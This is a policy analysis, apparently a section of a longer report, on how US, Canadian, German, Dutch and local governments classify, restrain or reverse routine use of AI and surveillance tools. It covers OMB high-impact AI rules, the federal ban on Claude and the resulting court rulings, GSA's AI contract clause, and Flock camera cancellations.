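Under OMB memo M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as people's rights, safety, and access to jobs, credit or public services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, forecasting crime, tracking vehicles over time in public spaces and matching faces in police work. Federal agents who use face search, license plate networks or predictive policing therefore start under the stricter rules for high-impact AI. The memo does not govern state and local police.

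An agency with a high-impact use must

- test the tool before deployment;
- write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews;
- monitor the tool for harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

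The memo gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply and required them to stop any use that fell short. It covered systems they already used, so established practice was not exempt. The Biden administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had about two years to prepare.

An agency can avoid some or all of the safeguards in three ways. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Only that officer can waive a safeguard, after finding in writing that it would raise overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and the officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. An official can also determine that a use presumed to be high-impact doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, and document this for the chief AI officer.

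That third option is the easiest for a permanent tool. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish summaries of waivers and determinations, but OMB's reporting instructions set a publication date only for the waivers. Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. By contrast, agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

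Some of those determinations may be right. OMB noted in M-25-21 that AI can play a part in a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. Without such a limit, an agency would need an impact assessment to use AI to correct the grammar in an asylum letter. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is clearer, but the same reviewers would have to assess many more uses.

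### How long does an official look?

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, interpreted the definition for recruiters on 27 August 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) told agencies that they might be compromising "efficiency and quality" by not using AI. Kupor also advised that several common uses, including résumé screening, are generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and decides on that basis. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without such a review, the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure.

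This reading is reasonable, but it makes the category depend on how much time officials have. Suppose a vacancy attracts 400 applicants. Reading every file for 15 minutes takes 100 hours and is an independent review. Reading only the AI summaries, at two minutes each, takes about 13 hours and almost certainly isn't. The agency would have the same software and written procedure in both cases, and OMB's inventory form has no field for how long officials spend on each file. OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* reports that hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, so recruiters are under pressure to read less.

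Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that clear instructions were generally a positive step. But he objected that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will influence who gets the job and may still escape the safeguards for high-impact uses. OPM also runs the government's shared hiring platforms and plans to add more AI features to them, so recruiters will get these features from the same agency that has already said common uses are generally not high-impact. OPM Director Scott Kupor left the final determination to each agency and wrote that a high-impact label does not forbid a use.

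### What the inventories show

The latest inventories list more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies, 69 per cent more than in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. A year earlier, under the Biden administration's broader definition, they classed 351, or 16.5 per cent, that way.

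Part of that fall comes from NASA, which raised its total from 18 uses to 425, mainly by reporting research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 per cent. The Brookings analysis avoids this problem by comparing individual uses that appear in both years. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the stricter label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Another eight uses gained it. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

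More than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. Agencies may have applied safeguards they did not report, and several filled in more of the form around the deadline.

| Agency | What it did around the April deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others to pre-deployment or retirement |
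| Labor | Paused or ended every use that fell short, according to a spokesperson |
| NASA | Reported one high-impact use, still without an independent review |
| Energy | Changed two Copilot deployments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory to "not high-impact" |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Made the same change for a records management system |
| Homeland Security, Justice and three other departments | Posted no update |

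The Energy Department may have been right about Copilot, since most of what people do with an office assistant is harmless. But the same program can draft an invitation or an assessment of a colleague's performance, and its inventory entry stays the same. The *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025) bars National Archives staff from using the agency's approved assistant for anything high-impact unless the chief AI officer agrees. This keeps an approval step for a tool that is otherwise open to everyone, but it relies on staff to notice when a use is high-impact.

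The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late, and filled in most of the missing safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased its previously published safeguard details. The department also downgraded a visa database with face recognition, arguing that it was only an advanced search function. British police similarly defend their face search by saying that people make the decisions. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the safeguards.

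An agency can also leave a use out of its inventory. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency had omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, and OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact. The agency's managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. A pilot can be exempt from the safeguards, but agencies still have to list it.

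### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They counted who used each system, who had built it and what data it drew on. They also coded the descriptions for what the algorithm does, what procedures surround it and how much judgement staff keep. One researcher did the first coding and settled doubtful cases with the other three. The team did not measure agreement between independent coders, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

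The listed systems come from only 42 of more than 200 federal organizations. Some of the others may not use AI, but the study could not identify which. About 86 per cent of the listed systems are for government employees, and many entries describe a tool that saves time or reduces a backlog. Nearly a quarter of entries don't specify what data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to interpret the results, and many don't mention any risk of error.

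The description "for employees" is a poor guide to what is at stake in a system's use. One border agency tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Officers use the tool, but the people it flags are members of the public, and the entry includes almost no information about how officers check the results.

The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications and that critics have questioned for years. The government may have left it out or listed it under another name. Either way, an applicant who searches for Chinook will find nothing. Das and colleagues argue that the register therefore leads officials and the public to treat whatever is listed as the AI that needs explaining. Their evidence supports this as a risk, but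 they did not study how anyone uses the register. A department may also train its staff well without mentioning the training in an entry.

### Does routine use also bring scrutiny?

When everyone shares a tool, the evidence about its use is in one place. The National Physical Laboratory could learn something about face search in every British force by testing one algorithm. Reporters could count immigration searches because thousands of police departments typed their reasons into the same form. OMB's common format allowed Brookings to find the 32 downgrades. Australian government agencies also publish AI statements in a common format, and an online tracker records each revision, so anyone can compare versions. The July 2025 version of the National Archives of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* described limited use and pilots. By January 2026, the archives had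 given staff general access to approved tools.

Scrutiny sometimes changed what agencies did. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and published the tool's safeguards. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which had estimated since 2019 how likely immigrants were to evade the authorities. It also retired a résumé screener it had classed as high-impact, a month before OPM advised that résumé screening generally isn't high-impact. ICE gave no public reason for either decision, so the inventory may not have influenced them.

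In these cases, sharing a tool made its faults easier to find, but finding them did not reliably lead anyone to correct the tool or stop using it. British police chiefs knew of the bias when they restored the old threshold, and Flock cut back the logs that had exposed searches. Among the uses that Brookings could match, federal agencies lowered the risk label four times as often as they raised it. When officials did act, they changed the terms of use more often than they ended use.

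It is harder to say how much of this comes from established defaults. The Trump administration wanted faster adoption and narrowed the definition of risky AI for every use, new or old. If defaults were the main cause, agencies should have downgraded long-established tools more often than recent ones. OMB's inventory form has a field for when each use began, so a researcher could test this.

The cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude routine uses that nobody has examined. The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot became a public example only because an inspector general compared the agency's inventory with what its staff were doing.

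## What has restrained or reversed routine use?

Inspectors and reporters can expose a fault in a tool that is in routine use, but its use changes only when someone with power over the software, the contract or the law acts. The fastest withdrawal of an AI tool in the US government began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Many staff lost access to Claude the same day. The order did not follow from a fault exposed by inspectors or reporters.

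### One order, every agency

The order followed a dispute over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site. The Pentagon wanted to offer Claude there "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defence officials replied that no supplier should have a veto over the department. About an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

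The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what the agencies did next.

| Where staff used Claude | How quickly access ended |
|---|---|
| USAi, the shared platform | GSA announced an immediate suspension on 27 February |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked the same day |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended on 3 March |
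| Treasury | Gone by the end of the following week |
| Pentagon systems | Officials had 180 days to remove it |

On USAi, one team could switch off Claude for every participating agency. Elsewhere each agency had to act for itself, but the president's order made them do so within days, so the shared platform explains only part of the speed of the withdrawal. Staff on USAi lost Claude but could still use chatbots from other companies. The Pentagon needed longer because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

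GSA also removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, its main purchasing list. The Schedule had given state and local governments access to the same products, as FedScoop reported when GSA added them, so the removal also closed this route to new buyers outside the federal government.

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the order on 26 March. On 3 April, five weeks after removing Claude, GSA (2026) said it was restoring the earlier arrangements. Swift (2026) reported that federal workers soon received notices that they could log in again.

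Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. The government's lawyers had described the agencies as "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models". Lin rejected this because agency after agency had said it was carrying out the president's order. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law that Hegseth invoked also required him to find that no milder measure would do, but the Pentagon's file did not mention considering any. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

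Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington also let it keep removing Claude from its systems. The court upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling remains in effect for the civilian agencies.

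In 2024, British police chiefs used the same kind of central power to raise the face-search threshold for every force. They did it to reduce bias, a better reason than the one Lin found in the Anthropic case, and reversed the change within a month. A shared system lets whoever controls it act quickly, whatever the reason. If a chatbot began leaking tax records, the public would need a same-day shutdown. Requiring officials to write down their reasons at the time, and letting a court review them afterwards, would not slow that shutdown and would make a removal like the one in February harder to defend.

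### Terms that travel with the contract

On 6 March, a week after the ban, GSA published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that set terms for companies selling AI to the government. GSA planned to insert it into all new and existing Schedule contracts through one "mass modification", according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

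One clause can reach many buyers because agencies order from the single long-running contract that a company holds with GSA. When GSA changes that contract, an agency with 200 staff gets terms it could not have negotiated itself. Baden-Württemberg's police inherited Bavaria's terms with Palantir in the same way, including a price rise that hurried them into signing.

GSA proposed the AI clause through the process it uses for routine contract updates and gave the public two weeks to comment. After objections, it extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. In June, it published a revised version as a formal proposed rule, which drew more than 75 comments.

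*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes companies' objections, many of which were about responsibility. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold it to standards for systems it does not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the duties would pass down to people who publish free models and never see any government data. Those people could not comply, it argued, so agencies would lose their models. A coalition of government suppliers said that contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. Some companies warned that they might have to sell to government outside GSA. A central clause reaches everyone who buys through GSA, but it can also push sellers to other channels.

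GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a contractor must now

- tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias, weakens safety limits or makes the tool perform worse;
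- make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty;
- let hosting and support companies see government data only as far as their work requires;
- use its "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors.

The government may run its own automated tests and may suspend use of a model at any time. GSA met several objections by limiting the pass-down duties to subcontractors that handle government data, exempting fully open models from some of those duties, and excluding contractors' purely internal use of AI. The clause covers AI features inside office software, which agencies might not otherwise think of as AI purchases.

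Tillipman, a procurement scholar, said "Hallelujah" when GSA's AI acquisitions clause dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles", which she considered unworkable. Corynne McSherry of EFF still worried about tests for "unsolicited ideological content", because officials could decide that almost any view was ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the revised clause a significant improvement but thought it left officials a little room to coerce vendors. McSherry and Anex-Ries spoke to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

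The Anthropic case makes their concern more serious. In the June draft, the government could suspend a model only until the company had fixed its performance problems. Under the issued version, it can suspend a model that has no such problems. A company could still sue if it thought a suspension was retaliation, but it would have to prove the motive, and most officials would be more discreet about it than Trump and Hegseth were.

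The clause does little to change uses that are already routine. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, but contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing ones. GSA's new ChatGPT agreement, which can run until the end of 2028, took effect 18 days earlier, on 1 October. None of the duties that Will describes limits the purposes for which an agency may use a tool. The clause also gives only partial help with switching costs. If an agency ends an order because the company broke its terms, the company is liable for the cost of removing the tool only up to 25 per cent of the order's value.

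Contract terms can also loosen restraints. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon AI contract, which prevents suppliers from setting limits like Anthropic's.

### Two court rulings on pooled data

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against Hesse and Hamburg over automated police data analysis, but it did not ban the practice. Bäuerle writes that the court told legislators to make the power proportionate, as it had in nearly three dozen earlier cases on the information powers of security agencies.

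The court reasoned that police can learn something new about a person by combining records they already hold lawfully, so combining them needs its own justification. How strong that justification must be depends on which data the police include and what the software can do with them. If a law sets few limits on either, police may run an analysis only to protect interests as important as life or liberty, and only when facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. Legislators may allow analysis for less serious purposes if they restrict the data and the methods. The two state laws failed because they let police analyse almost any data by almost any method to prevent listed crimes, before there was a specific danger.

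Both states revised their laws, and Bäuerle writes that a "wave" of legislation followed in the federal government and other states. The ruling had set out how any state could create the power lawfully, including those that had never had it. The detectives' union BDK made use of this when its chairman, Dirk Peglow, called on interior ministers to pass the necessary rules as quickly as possible, so that officers would not have to work as they had 20 years earlier.

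Critics say the states used the court's permission but neglected its conditions. Bergemann and Kinz's *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (2026) points out that the court explained in detail how to make the analysis less intrusive, above all by limiting the data, and that legislators have made little use of this guidance. Botta's *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (2026) objects to police merging records about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search. It argues that the new laws are unconstitutional because they set no time limits for the pool and no threshold for entering it. The Society for Civil Rights, a campaign group, filed a complaint against Bavaria's law in July 2025 (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Verfassungsbeschwerde Art. 61a BayPAG* (2025)). Complaints against two of the new laws were still pending in September 2026.

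The analysis remained routine in Hesse. heise reported in 2025 that 2,000 officers had access to the state's version of Palantir's software and used it up to 15,000 times a year. That is roughly 100 times Bavaria's annual rate, although Bavaria has about twice as many people. Hesse's police had used the software habitually for years before the ruling. Bavaria's police started after it, and only specially trained investigators there may use the software. The two states may also count uses differently, so habit may not explain the whole gap.

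A Dutch court had gone further three years earlier in a case about SyRI (System Risk Indication). The system let the welfare ministry combine records from different public bodies, including tax, benefit, housing and debt records. A secret risk model then flagged people to be investigated for possible fraud. Local partnerships had to request each project, and they carried out only a handful, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI had not yet uncovered any fraud.

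On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that a government may use new technology against fraud. But the state had not disclosed how the model worked, so neither the court nor the people the model flagged could check it. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

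SyRI probably ended quickly in part because it had few regular users and had produced few results, whereas Hesse's police would have lost a tool they used every day. The idea of pooling data outlasted SyRI. A Dutch law that opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI" took effect in March 2025. It lets certain partnerships of public bodies share and analyse personal data, chiefly to fight organized crime.

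### Cities that turned off the cameras

At least 23 American jurisdictions ended or rejected programmes with Flock in 2025. By February 2026, NPR had counted at least 30 places that had cancelled contracts or switched off cameras since the start of 2025. Santa Cruz ended its contract in January 2026, and Mountain View turned off its cameras the next month.

Austin approved its cameras as a trial with an end date. In June 2025 officials withdrew a proposal to continue the programme, which lapsed without a cancellation vote. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract after a state audit found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. Flock removed most of the cameras and then put them back without permission, so the city sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered them.

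In May 2025, Denver's council unanimously rejected a two-year, $666,000 extension of the city's camera contract. The mayor then kept the cameras running under a shorter $498,500 contract, just below the $500,000 at which Denver's contracts need council approval. Because that requirement depended on the contract's value and not on the use of cameras, the mayor could keep them running despite the council's vote.

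These refusals have barely shrunk a network of several thousand agencies. A city that leaves protects its residents only from its own cameras, and those on the highway, in the next town and in the car park of a local shop may still record them. But leaving does protect people from searches that no local policy could have prevented, and the publicity probably helped persuade Flock to change its settings.

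### Do surveillance ordinances work?

Some cities try to decide whether police should have a surveillance technology before police buy it. By 2020 at least 14 places had passed laws on local police surveillance. Most required police to tell elected officials about a new technology, describe its likely effects, and write a policy on when they would use it, how they would store the data and how they would judge the results. The council would then approve or reject the proposal in public and review the tool periodically.

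Crump's *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (2021) proposed making these steps a condition of federal grants. She revisited the case of Oakland, where the council's original review of the Domain Awareness Center had lasted two minutes. Protests came after the city had spent millions of dollars. An early, properly informed vote could have saved that money whether the council approved the center or rejected it. Crump called the local laws "road-tested models" but gave no figures on whether they had changed what police buy.

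The evidence since then suggests that these ordinances more reliably lead councils to debate a technology than to reject it. Oakland's privacy commission advised against a large Flock contract in 2025, and the council approved it that December, with extra limits that residents would not otherwise have had. San Diego's council also approved plate readers in 2023 against the advice of its privacy board. Elected members are entitled to overrule their advisers. Police can also get around an outright ban. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which had both restricted face recognition, had asked officers in other places to run searches for them.

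Voters can also weaken an ordinance. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets police try a new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval for a policy on it. By then, officers will have cases that depend on the tool, and the city will be deciding whether to take it away. A good test of these ordinances would compare what police bought in cities with and without them, and would count proposals that police dropped before any vote, which council minutes don't record.

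### Which restraints lasted

| Case | Who acted | What they acted on | What changed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-search threshold, Britain | Police chiefs | Setting | Fewer false matches for about a month | Reversed |
| Ban on Claude | President, defence secretary and agencies | Access | Civilian staff lost it for about five weeks | Reversed, except at the Pentagon |
| GSA's AI clause | GSA | Terms of purchase | New duties for sellers | In force, mainly for new contracts |
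| German ruling | Constitutional Court | Legal conditions of use | States rewrote their laws or wrote new ones | In force, while the practice has spread |
| SyRI ruling | District court | Legal basis | The system ended | Still ended, but other data pooling is lawful |
| Flock cancellations | Cities and towns | Purchase | Cameras off locally | Largely in force, while the network has grown |
| Surveillance ordinances | Councils and voters | Purchase and use | More public debate and conditions | Weakened in San Francisco |

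Changes to settings and access were the quickest to take effect and to disappear, because the people who order such a change can usually reverse it. Courts and legislatures were slower, but their decisions lasted longer. However, the German ruling became a set of conditions for continued use, and the planned British law on face search may do the same.

Restraints ended a use completely only where few people depended on it. SyRI had run a handful of projects, a town with five cameras could take them down, and the departments that dropped PredPol kept all their own records. The table leaves out cases where nobody tried to restrain a use, so it cannot show how often restraints succeed. After two months, it is also too early to know how the GSA clause will work. The table does suggest that timing matters more than who acts, since a weak body such as a town council could stop a tool before it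 spread, but Germany's highest court did not stop one that police already relied on.

### Four proposed safeguards

Setting data sharing to off by default did not stop Flock's national search, because most police customers turned sharing on to get access to other agencies' cameras. An off setting works better when nobody gains from changing it without thinking, as with the controls Flock introduced for federal users in 2026. The setting also needs a check that the software matches the policy. If Mountain View's council had received an automatic monthly list of the agencies able to search its cameras, it could have spotted the unapproved ones within weeks. A legal ban on sharing, such as Virginia's, is stronger than a default setting because a police department cannot waive it in exchange for access.

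Expiry dates have a better record. They require a tool's supporters to act to keep it, instead of requiring opponents to win a vote to stop it. Supporters in Austin did not act, and the cameras were switched off. An expiry date does not guarantee a real choice, though. Denver's mayor bypassed the council, Hesse's legislators met the court's deadline by passing a new law, and Bavaria expects to extend its Palantir contract because no replacement is ready. An expiry date is therefore most useful if officials must publish results and test alternatives well before it. The legal power to use a tool should expire as well as the contract, because a government can change suppliers and keep the practice, as North Rhine-Westphalia did.

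Publishing renewal prices in advance addresses a narrower problem. In the earlier invented example, where the fee doubles after a cheap first year, an agency would pay £320,000 over five years, including entry costs, for a benefit of £250,000. If it knew the later price at the start, it would refuse the deal or bargain. Federal agencies had no such information when their cheap chatbot deals began, and in October Wilkinson described them as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". GSA said only that it would renew expiring offers "where appropriate". Published prices protect only the buyer, not the people affected by the tool. British forces paid no licence fee for each face search, so publishing prices would not have reduced the number of false matches.

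Requiring a new approval for each new purpose is the most direct safeguard against function creep. It is less burdensome than requiring a warrant for every search, because officials approve each purpose only once, and it does not disrupt uses they have already approved. Oakland's city council took a similar approach in 2014 when it limited the Domain Awareness Center to the port, so that any extension across the city would need another decision.

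Approval restrains routine use only if it is specific. Bavarian politicians had justified Palantir's software mainly by pointing to threats such as terrorist attacks, but more than 20 of the state's first hundred or so analyses concerned crimes such as those against property. Bavaria's data protection commissioner, Thomas Petri, warned that routine use would expose many innocent people to police action. The interior ministry correctly replied that the law's list of crimes included property crimes. Parliament had approved this purpose in advance, in a category so broad that the police needed no further permission.

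Someone also has to notice when a search serves a new purpose. Officers on Flock's network often gave vague reasons for their searches, and if they had to choose from a menu of approved purposes, they would be tempted to pick whichever one allowed the search. An outside reviewer would need to check the stated purposes of a random sample of searches against the case files, though sampling is better at catching widespread mislabelling than one officer's misuse.
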